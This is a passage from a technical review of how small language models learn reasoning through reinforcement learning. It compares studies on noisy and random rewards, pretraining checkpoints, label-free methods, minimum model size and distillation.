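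### Reasoning that supports the answer

Llama generalized worse than the Qwen models, although its answers were more diverse. Rahman and colleagues measured diversity to test whether a model saturates quickly because it tries too few approaches. They sampled 16 answers to each of eight problems, had GPT-4o group the answers by solution method, and calculated a diversity score from the size of the groups.

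The score itself may be part of the reason. If K is the number of groups and pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, it is

$$D = \frac{N_{\text{eff}} - 1}{K - 1}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The score measures how evenly a model spreads its answers over the methods it uses, not how many methods it uses. A model that divides its 16 answers equally between two methods scores 1, the maximum, while a model that uses one method 12 times and four others once each scores only 0.37.

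The researchers also measured faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. OpenAI's o3 model scored each response 1 if the reasoning led to the answer, 0.5 if it had serious gaps and 0 if the answer didn't follow from it, so a wrong answer could still score 1. The sugar response would score 0 because its working led to 68.4 grams rather than its final answer.

Two other language models gave similar ratings. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when raters always agree, was 0.752 for one and 0.649 for the other. This check used only answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so the ratings of Llama's answers are less certain. A small human check found fair agreement.

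In mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers had reasoning that supported them, which fits the idea that it had memorized many of the answers. In the other two subjects, faithfulness alone didn't distinguish the models. Nearly all of them scored high in science, and Qwen and Llama scored about the same on graph puzzles. The researchers then calculated diversity among faithful answers only, and this combined measure identified the model that generalized best in all three subjects. They adopted it after seeing the simpler measures fall short, so it still needs testing on other models.

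It's also hard to tell whether unfaithful reasoning causes a model to memorize answers or results from memorizing them. The researchers rated answers to the same eight problems the model was training on. Once a model has memorized that the answer to one of them is 12, it can earn the reward whatever reasoning it writes first.

### Preparing a 3B Llama model

To look for a cause, Rahman and colleagues changed what Llama-3.2-3B learned before reinforcement learning. They first continued ordinary next-token training on one copy of the base model, using 52 billion tokens of mathematics. This step, called continual pretraining, added about 0.6% to the roughly 9 trillion tokens in the original pretraining.

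They then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to copies of the base model and of the model with extra pretraining, using the same 43,500 mathematics problems for each. Some copies learned to write a long reasoning trace followed by a solution, and the others learned to write only the solution. The researchers had checked that every trace ended in the correct answer. The fifth model was Meta's instruction-tuned version, which they used without further preparation.

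The table gives the result of reinforcement learning for each model under three kinds of reward.

| Preparation | Eight problems, correct labels | Majority vote | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, SFT on solutions only | no clear gain | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| Base model, SFT on reasoning traces | modest gain | modest gain | no clear gain |
| Extra pretraining, SFT on solutions only | no clear gain | no clear gain | modest gain |
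| Extra pretraining, SFT on reasoning traces | largest gain | largest gain | largest gain |
| Meta's instruction tuning | flat or worse | flat or worse | flat or worse |

All five models have the same size and architecture, so the differences must come from their earlier training. Formatting is less likely to explain them than it was in the comparison of Qwen and Llama, because all five models had already learned to write complete answers. This experiment is therefore the study's best evidence that earlier training can give a small model a tolerance for wrong labels.

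Rahman and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are necessary for substantial learning and that extra pretraining amplifies their effect. When 70% of the labels were wrong, though, extra pretraining seems to have mattered more than the traces. Neither model without extra pretraining clearly improved, while one of the models with it improved modestly without any traces. The traces did make the model's reasoning more faithful and delay saturation, as the researchers had predicted.

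The experiment covers one model, one subject and one level of noise, and the researchers describe these gains mainly through training curves. They don't show how the five models perform on the same large problem set with correct labels, so the prepared model may have become better at learning from any reward without becoming more resistant to noise. One result also conflicts with their earlier runs, in which the instruction-tuned Llama model gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 from eight correctly labelled problems. In this comparison it gained nothing from eight, possibly because the researchers had raised the answer limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

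### Why Zhu and Kang found more damage

Zhu and Kang also trained a Qwen model on its own wrong answers and found no safe level of noise. The model lost 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. If the loss grew linearly between those two results, it would be roughly 3 points at 30% wrong labels and 7 points at 70%.

Much of the disagreement comes from reading this report's question in two ways. Rahman and colleagues mainly asked whether a model still improves when some labels are wrong. A model that gains 30 points with correct labels can lose 7 of them to noise and still improve a great deal. Zhu and Kang asked whether a model trained on noisy labels does as well as one trained on correct labels. A loss of 3 points at 30% noise could therefore count as "close to clean" in one study and as damage in the other.

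The wrong labels also differed. Zhu and Kang removed the 16.4% of their supposedly wrong labels that appeared to be correct, while Rahman and colleagues relied on a rule-based checker to decide which answers were wrong. If 16.4% of Rahman and colleagues' supposedly wrong labels were also correct, their actual noise would have been about 59% rather than 70%. The share may be below 16.4%, because they kept only problems for which the checker had accepted at least one of the model's answers.

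Which problems received the wrong labels may matter even more. Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that their model already favoured as answers, so it often earned a reward for giving them. Rahman and colleagues also relabelled problems that their models usually solved. If a model solves a problem in 15 of 16 rollouts, its most common wrong answer appears in at most about one rollout in 16. A group of eight rollouts then has at least about a 60% chance of containing no rewarded answer, in which case the wrong label has no effect on that step.

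The two studies also used different models and training settings. Zhu and Kang used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while most of the other study's mathematics runs used models with 1.5B and 3B parameters. Zhu and Kang's learning rate was five times as high, which could make each wrong label more harmful.

The two studies also measured accuracy differently. Zhu and Kang scored one answer per problem, built by choosing the most likely token at every step. Rahman and colleagues usually averaged over 16 random samples. If a model starts giving the answers it already favours more consistently, its average over random samples can rise even if its single most likely answer doesn't improve. This probably isn't the main reason the studies disagree, because the Qwen models also tolerated heavy noise in additional results that scored the most likely answer.

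### One 7B model at different stages of training

Comparing Qwen with Llama leaves many differences uncontrolled. Mao and colleagues avoided most of them by using 37 checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-2-7B. Of these, 25 came from its main pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text. The other 12 came from mid-training, a later stage on selected text with more task-focused material.

The researchers ran 500 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with four rollouts per step. Four runs rewarded correct answers, and eight rewarded each answer by coin flip. The table gives accuracy on 200 other problems for six of the checkpoints.

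| Tokens seen | Before | Correct rewards, mean | Correct rewards, best run | Random rewards, mean | Random rewards, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 462 billion | 3.5% | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 839 billion | 3.5% | 31.1% | 55.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 3,896 billion | 2.5% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
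| 13 billion into mid-training | 19.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 7.3% | 20.0% |

Mao and colleagues describe three stages. At first neither correct nor random rewards help, later the model learns from correct ones, and in mid-training it sometimes, but not reliably, improves even with random ones. At 5 billion tokens into mid-training, four of the eight runs with random rewards ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

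The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both began at 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%, respectively. The averages were 5.3% and 31.1%, so the difference doesn't depend on one lucky run. Each of the four runs from the later checkpoint scored higher than its counterpart from the earlier one, though four pairs are too few for a conventional test to rule out chance.

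To describe what the starting score misses, Mao and colleagues introduce reachability, the highest average score that a model can reach with a given amount of training. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta) = \sup_{A} \mathbb{E}\left[J(A_B(\theta))\right]$$

where θ is the starting model, A is one of the permitted training methods, B is the training budget and J is now the test score rather than Youden's index. The expectation averages over the random choices made during training. Reachability therefore concerns the average result of the best method, and a single method's average is a lower bound on it. The best of four or eight runs is a different quantity, which tends to rise as researchers add more runs.

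The later checkpoint may have sampled right answers more often than the earlier one, even though both started at 3.5%. That score counts only each model's most likely answer to a problem, while training uses random samples. More right answers among those samples would have given GRPO more to reinforce.

Readiness also depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens of training, correct rewards barely helped with arithmetic, but they raised accuracy from 3.0% to about 97% on questions that required combining facts from the prompt. In code generation, correct rewards brought consistent gains only in mid-training. The arithmetic results also partly reflect familiarity, because OLMo-2's mid-training text included many similar word problems.

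### Identical answers and identical rewards

Chen and colleagues suggested that random rewards work better for stronger models because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. Mao and colleagues tested whether this was enough to explain the difference by training two checkpoints on the same answers with the same coin-flip rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and both trained on each set in 16 paired runs.

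| Answers written by | Model trained | Before | Mean after | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from both sets of answers, although the number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was the same for both models. Something about the model being trained must therefore matter too. But the statistical support is limited, because only one of six planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, both models trained on the pretraining checkpoint's answers, and the mid-training checkpoint's score changed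 more, whether up or down.

The scoring method creates a bigger problem, because the pretraining checkpoint often answered a question and then made up another, and the scoring program could grade a number from the made-up one. When the researchers ignored everything after the start of a new question, this checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the mid-training checkpoint's rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%. The pretraining checkpoint had seemed weaker, but by this measure it began far ahead. Training then lowered its average to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on whose answers it trained on, and raised the mid-training checkpoint's to 38.4% or 39.3%.

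The two models still responded differently, but a low starting score did not always mean that the model couldn't do the arithmetic. This also affects the 79.5-point average gain from correct rewards at the end of pretraining, which would be about 40 points if the other scoring rule left the trained models' scores unchanged. The pair of checkpoints that started at 3.5% may have had similar problems.

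The gains from random rewards also depend on how strictly the answer's format is graded. Of the 96 random-reward runs that started from mid-training checkpoints, 15 ended with accuracy above 50%. When the researchers required the answer to appear on the line the prompt asked for, all 15 fell below 50%, and most scored zero or close to it. Many of the models' numbers were right, but the models had not learned to follow the instructions about where to put them.

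In another experiment, the researchers kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced each problem with random tokens, then trained the last mid-training checkpoint with random rewards. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but the average fell to 17.5%, so the best run alone would be misleading. When they also removed the instruction, no run ended above 23%. The instruction apparently brought out arithmetic habits that random updates could strengthen or damage.

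### What a 1.7B model needed

The most relevant results for small models come from SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model trained on a very large amount of text for its size. Mao and colleagues tested four of its checkpoints on the same arithmetic problems, with two runs using correct rewards and eight using random rewards for each checkpoint.

| Tokens seen | Before | Correct rewards, both runs | Random rewards, mean | Random rewards, best run |
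|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 trillion | 0.5% | 1.0%, 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 5.77 trillion | 0.0% | 0.5%, 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| 9.96 trillion | 1.0% | 3.0%, 1.0% | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| 10.75 trillion | 3.0% | 54.0%, 78.0% | 4.7% | 7.5% |

This model learned almost nothing from even perfect rewards until late in pretraining. After only 8% more text, it could learn from them, although its starting score had risen by just 2 points. Its size hadn't changed, so 1.7B parameters were enough for this task once the model had the right pretraining. The four checkpoints don't show whether it needed more text or a different kind of text. The timing of the change is also uncertain because each checkpoint had only two runs with perfect rewards.

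At the last checkpoint, random rewards still brought no large gain. The researchers didn't test a reward with some errors, which would fall between the correct and random rewards, so the results can't show how much noise SmolLM2 would have tolerated once it was ready to learn.

Neither study compared models of different sizes after the same earlier training, so they show only that size isn't sufficient. Size may still affect how much earlier training a model needs. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the 8B Llama model transferred its gains to other subjects better than the 3B version did, although it still saturated faster than the Qwen models. OLMo-2-7B began to learn arithmetic from correct rewards after 0.84 trillion tokens, while SmolLM2-1.7B still hadn't after nearly 12 times as many. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so by then the smaller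 model had used almost three times as much. However, the two models were trained on different mixtures of text, which could explain the delay as easily as their sizes could.

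## Is there a smallest model that can learn to reason this way?

Researchers' estimates of the smallest model that can reason range from under 1 billion to about 7 billion parameters. The estimates differ mainly because they come from different tasks, starting models and rewards. Size seems to matter most when the reward is based only on the model's own outputs, without correct answers to check them against.

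### Training without labels

Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B to 7B parameters on mathematics problems without reference answers. They tested two existing substitutes for a verifier. Majority voting rewards the model's most common answer. Intuitor rewards confidence, measured by how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over its vocabulary. The table compares both with GRPO on correct labels, and its last column shows results for CuMa, the researchers' own label-free method.

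| Model and test | Before | Correct labels | Majority vote | Confidence | CuMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, MATH-500 | 23.4% | 33.8% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 32.8% |
| 0.5B, GSM8K | 26.4% | 25.1% | 26.4% | 0.7% | 32.9% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 57.4% | 53.6% | 47.0% | 54.2% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 55.3% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 44.6% | 60.0% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 54.2% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 59.6% | 64.4% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 73.3% | 66.5% | 74.6% | 26.6% | 72.9% |
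| 7B, MATH-500 | 58.2% | 73.8% | 73.6% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 81.5% | 85.7% | 84.4% | 78.2% | 84.5% |

On MATH-500, majority voting worked almost as well as correct labels for the 7B model but reduced the 0.5B model's score to zero. The 0.5B model gained 10 points with correct labels, so it was large enough to learn something from these problems and failed with majority voting because of the reward.

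Much of the 1.5B model's apparent gain on MATH-500 is probably formatting, because its starting score of 3.8% is far below both its 55.3% on the easier GSM8K and the 29.6% that Zeng and colleagues measured on MATH-500 for the same model. The 0.5B model's GSM8K score after majority voting is identical to its starting score, which seems inconsistent with its collapse on MATH-500 and may be a copying error. The 3B model also got worse in one case, losing 47 points on GSM8K with the confidence reward.

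With majority voting, the amount of reward noise depends on the model's ability. Suppose 40% of a model's rollouts on a problem give the right answer and 30% agree on one wrong answer. With enough samples, the right answer wins the vote and the reward is perfect (J = 1). If a weaker model gives the right answer only 20% of the time and still gives that wrong answer 30% of the time, the wrong answer wins. No right answers are then rewarded, but 37.5% of wrong ones are (0.3/0.8), so J is −0.375. Random errors create no such threshold, because their rates don't depend on the model. The threshold for label-free training is therefore in the model's success rate on each problem rather than its number of parameters.

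Roy and colleagues' observations fit this account. Early in training, the 0.5B model's groups often contained no right answer, so the vote could only pick a wrong one. The model did much better when they trained it on only the two easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels than when they added harder problems, and it nearly collapsed once they included level 4.

CuMa keeps the majority vote but starts with the easiest problems and works up through five levels of difficulty. Another language model writes extra problems of known difficulty. CuMa also ignores any problem on which no two rollouts agree, because the vote would otherwise choose one answer arbitrarily and GRPO would reinforce it strongly. With these changes, the 0.5B model came within a point of the MATH-500 score it reached when trained with correct labels. Two matching wrong answers are still enough to produce a reward, so the method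 depends on the easy problems to make early votes reliable.

### One GPU for a day

Correct labels don't guarantee improvement either. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, a paper from a student workshop at the computational linguistics conference EACL, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 7,000 mathematics problems. Each run used one A40 GPU for at most 24 hours and cost about $7. To save memory, they froze the original weights and trained only an adapter, a set of added matrices whose capacity depends on a number called the rank.

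With the highest-rank adapters, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct improved on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B got worse. Khan and colleagues call the declines collapses and suggest that "noisy" updates disrupted models that Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics. The noise they refer to is the effect of cheap, short training, since the reward used correct labels.

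The declines differed greatly in size. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's plotted scores stayed between about 65% and 69%, so it lost at most about 4 points. Qwen3-0.6B's scores collapsed from about 60% to 20%, though the length limit may have contributed. Its answers averaged more than 3,100 tokens against a limit of 3,584, so many must have been cut off and earned nothing even if their reasoning was sound.

Earlier mathematical training can't be the whole explanation, because the model that gained most also had plenty of it. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, rose from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024. It may mainly have learned to finish within the limit, since *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025) lists 43.1% for the same model without this extra training.

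The competition results for the two general-purpose models are also suspicious. All 18 of their scores changed by at most 0.1 points after training, although both models had improved on MATH-500. Perhaps the final evaluation ran without the adapters.

### Clean rewards at 0.5B and 1.5B

Full training with a rule-based checker gives more favourable results. Zeng and colleagues trained each base model on GSM8K and MATH problems of a difficulty suited to that model. The averages below cover six mathematics tests.

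| Base model | Average before | Average after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5% | 36.1% | 29.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% | 18.6% | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | 13.6% | 23.0% |

After training, the 0.5B Qwen model scored higher than a Mistral model 14 times its size and almost as high as the 8B Llama model. The share of answers that split a problem into steps rose four- to fivefold in the 0.5B and 1.5B models, which also checked their work and enumerated cases more often. The 7B Qwen model already did these things before training, so the smaller models had more of these habits to learn.

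It is less clear how much of the 0.5B model's gain was new ability. *A Technical Study into Small Reasoning Language Models* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a MATH-500 score of 31.4% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model, so Zeng and colleagues' training brought the base model only about 3 points past that version. Zhuang and colleagues then trained the instruction-tuned version with GRPO on the 7,000 GSM8K training problems. Its GSM8K score rose from 45.5% to 54.0%, but its MATH-500 score rose by only 1 point, or five questions. There was little sign that the improvement on GSM8K carried over to harder problems.

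Imitation did worse than reinforcement learning at this size. Fine-tuning the same model on worked GSM8K solutions lowered its GSM8K score to 30.9%, and fine-tuning it on solutions from a larger model lowered it to 42.3%. Some runs that applied reinforcement learning after imitation failed to converge.

The open-source project TinyZero used a clean reward to train models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Its developers reported that the Qwen2.5-0.5B base model failed to learn to reason, while the 3B model learned to search and check its work. Whether the 0.5B model is large enough can thus depend on whether the task is a number puzzle or school mathematics.

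Reinforcement learning may even add more to smaller models than to larger ones. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the open OLMo 2 models whose training ended with either reinforcement learning or imitation. They conclude that reinforcement learning built reasoning ability in the smaller models but mostly made the larger ones quicker to find answers they could already produce. Their smallest model had 7B parameters, so the pattern may not hold below that size.

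### A task on which 3B was too small

The best evidence for a higher limit comes from a task that leaves little room for partial understanding. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave models a network of ten yes-or-no variables, with the probabilities that connect them, and asked for the probability distribution of one variable. The questions came in three types:

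- association, where the model learns the value of another variable
- intervention, where someone sets another variable to a chosen value
- counterfactual, where the model must work out what would have happened under a different setting, given what did happen

An exact answer requires marginalization, or adding up the probabilities over every variable the question doesn't mention. The reward was clean, and an answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.01 of the true distribution after rounding to two decimal places. A correctly formatted answer earned a small bonus.

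The researchers trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 3B, 7B and 32B with GRPO. Before training, all three tried to marginalize step by step. After training, the 7B and 32B models did this more systematically, summing out one or two variables at a time, and made fewer errors. The 3B model mostly stopped calculating and stated an answer directly. Another language model, o4-mini, classified the methods, and the lead author agreed with 37 of the 40 classifications checked.

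The 3B model's step-by-step attempts had rarely been correct, so the reward seldom reinforced them. Lu and colleagues blame this low initial success rate rather than the model's size itself. Their result shows that a small model can stop writing out its reasoning even when the reward contains no errors. Lv and colleagues' 3B model also lost its written reasoning, but it was trained with a learned reward model.

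In this experiment, the minimum size for association and intervention questions lies somewhere between 3B and 7B. Reinforcement learning beat training on the final answers alone at 7B and 32B, but not at 3B. On counterfactual questions, it had no advantage at any size. Even the 32B model didn't attempt the standard method, which builds a second copy of the network for the imagined case, and describing that method in the prompt barely helped. The minimum size therefore depends on the type of question. A curriculum that began with questions involving only two or three variables might also help the 3B model learn to reason this way.

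### Twenty-nine examples

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models to imitate as few as 29 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The 32B model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5B and 7B models gained little or got worse, even though they got better at predicting similar solutions. An adapter with 0.03% as many trainable parameters also worked for the 32B model, so its success didn't depend on having more parameters to adjust.

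This limit applies to imitation from very few examples. Morris and colleagues improved a 7B Qwen model considerably by training 13 parameters, but they used reinforcement learning and many more problems. A model that can't learn long reasoning from 29 examples may still learn to favour the best of its own answers. The failure of imitation at 7B therefore gives little reason to expect reinforcement learning to fail at that size.

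### The 1.6B threshold

Hsiao and Dutta (2025) give the most specific figure in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*. They tested 23 open models with fewer than 10B parameters by putting a few worked examples in the prompt and asking for step-by-step answers. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, models above 1.6B did markedly better than models below 1.5B, except for Apple's OpenELM family. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what models could learn from rewards.

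The models on either side of the gap also differ in much more than size. The largest model below it is GPT-2 XL, which has 1.54 billion parameters. OpenAI released it in 2019 and trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text. Just above the gap is Stable LM 2 1.6B, from 2024, whose training data included far larger collections of web text, code and mathematics. Five years of progress in pretraining could easily explain a difference that appears to come from 100 million extra parameters.

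On logic problems built from invented facts, the gap lay between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters for proof by cases, and between 1.5 and 1.6 billion for proof by contradiction. The GPT-2 models were at a further disadvantage because longer prompts didn't fit, so they received three worked examples for these problems, compared with eight for the others.

Hsiao and Dutta also showed that training can move models past the limit. They fine-tuned six models of at most 355 million parameters on 1,800 worked logic examples. The models then did much better on four of the six rules, even without examples in the prompt. Proofs that need longer chains of steps remained hard.

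### A million parameters, or a single layer

Written steps can help a model more than a thousand times smaller if the task is simple enough. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained models of about 1 million parameters on Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets such as ([]). Each string describes a tree, with inner brackets as branches of outer ones. In one task, the model had to give the path to the deepest point of the tree. Some models learned to answer at once, and others learned to write out steps that each removed part of the tree until only the answer was left.

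When the researchers left medium-depth trees out of training and tested on them, accuracy was 80.5% without steps and 98.0% with them. Replacing the steps with meaningless dots reduced accuracy to 4.3%, so the content of the steps mattered, not just the extra tokens. But on the shallowest trees, whose solutions needed more steps than any in training, models did worse with steps (21.6%) than without them (39.6%).

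These models learned the steps by copying correct examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward could have taught them. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) address that question mathematically for a single-layer model in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The model receives a starting point and the links of two separate chains, in any order. It must name the end of the chain containing that point, and it earns a reward of 1 only if its final answer is right.

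Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can always solve this task in one step, whatever its parameters. A single layer is enough if the model can write down intermediate points. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning leads such a model to follow the chain link by link, even though the reward doesn't score the links and much less efficient methods would receive the same reward.

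The proof requires enough easy examples, which start close to the end of a chain. A model trained on them also learns to handle longer chains. Without them, its behaviour barely changes, even if training time grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The proof also assumes a perfect reward and makes simplifications, such as letting the model output only points on the chains. It still rules out a universal minimum size, because a model with one layer can learn multi-step reasoning from rewards when the task and examples suit it.

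### Small models with large teachers

Many small models with high reasoning scores first learned from a larger model, so their scores are weaker evidence than they seem that small models can learn to reason through reinforcement learning. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists distillation, other forms of compression and reinforcement learning as routes to a small reasoning model. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. Developers often combine distillation with reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to tell what the reward contributed.

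Dang and Ngo, for example, began with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning solutions generated with the help of much larger models. They then applied GRPO with correct labels on four GPUs for less than a day, which cost about $42.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B model, before GRPO | 82.8% | 62.9% | 28.8% | 48.9% |
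| Run 1, 18,615 problems | 83.8% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 53.0% |
| Run 2, 7,000 problems of mixed difficulty | 85.4% | 80.0% | 30.0% | 55.7% |
| Run 3, same problems, reward for concise answers | 84.4% | 72.5% | 46.7% | 56.3% |

The model had most of its ability before reinforcement learning began. The distilled model already scored 82.8% on MATH-500, and GRPO added less than 3 points. Zeng and colleagues' 1.5B model scored only 59.0% after its training. The 46.7% on AIME 2024 attracted attention because it exceeded the score of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. But the test has only 30 problems, and the other two runs solved just five fewer.

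The gains also faded quickly. In the first two runs, accuracy peaked within 50 to 100 steps and then declined. By step 200, the model was mixing languages. Dang and Ngo suspect that the tight limit on answer length and the model's multilingual training caused these problems.

Scores like these show that 1.5 billion parameters are enough for a good deal of mathematical reasoning, but not that a 1.5B model could have learned it solely through rewards for its own answers. A large model first had to produce the solutions, so the results also depend on that model's size.

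The same doubt applies to newer models. Alibaba trained the small Qwen3 models largely by distillation from bigger ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) notes that no primary source documents how Alibaba made the small Qwen3.5 models. Jayadas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B without a teacher, but they can't say whether the model had one earlier.

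### Why the limit moves

Jayadas and colleagues' experiment also shows that the choice of reward can determine whether a model of a given size learns well. Their model answers questions by searching Wikipedia, reading the results and searching again if needed. They trained it with GRPO on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts, and tested it on seven sets of questions, six of which it hadn't trained on. The best run raised the average share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer from 9.2% to 35.2%. Earlier researchers had found pure reinforcement learning too unstable to teach searching to models of 0.5B to 1B and had turned to distillation.

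The reward was imperfect because it compared words rather than meanings. In the strictest version, only an exact match earned a point, so if the reference is "Marie Curie", the correct answer "Marie Skłodowska Curie" earns nothing. Another version used the F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the answer. Under F1, the longer name earns 0.8, but the wrong answer "Pierre Curie" also earns 0.5. This version therefore reduces false negatives but introduces partial false positives.

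In runs of equal length, exact matching did worst for this small model with all three random seeds, even when the researchers measured success by exact matches. A likely reason is that it often gave every answer in a group the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from. At a success rate of 9%, all five rollouts in a group fail about 62% of the time. Partial credit contains some errors, but it separates better answers from worse ones in many of these groups.

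The 35.2% score is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same questions they report results on. The starting score also depended heavily on the prompt. Before any training, the researchers raised it about elevenfold by trying different prompts.

Longer tasks raise the minimum model size, because a model has to get more steps right before it earns any reward. Easier training problems or a larger training budget would lower that minimum without any change to the model.

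A model's capability also depends on much besides its parameter count. *Analysis of Emergence of Reasoning in Language Models*, which covers models under 3B, links reasoning ability to layer width and the diversity and coherence of the pretraining text, as well as to size. Improving any of these can make a smaller model ready to learn, just as SmolLM2-1.7B became ready late in its pretraining.

Small models have improved quickly between generations. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, from 2024, scored 31.4% on MATH-500, and Qwen3-0.6B, from 2025, scored 55.6% without using its reasoning mode. That is close to the 59.0% that Zeng and colleagues reached by applying reinforcement learning to a Qwen2.5 model with more than twice as many parameters. Distillation probably explains part of the improvement, and some of the test problems may have been in the newer model's training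 data. Even so, a developer who starts from the newer model has far more right answers to reinforce, with a model of almost the same size.
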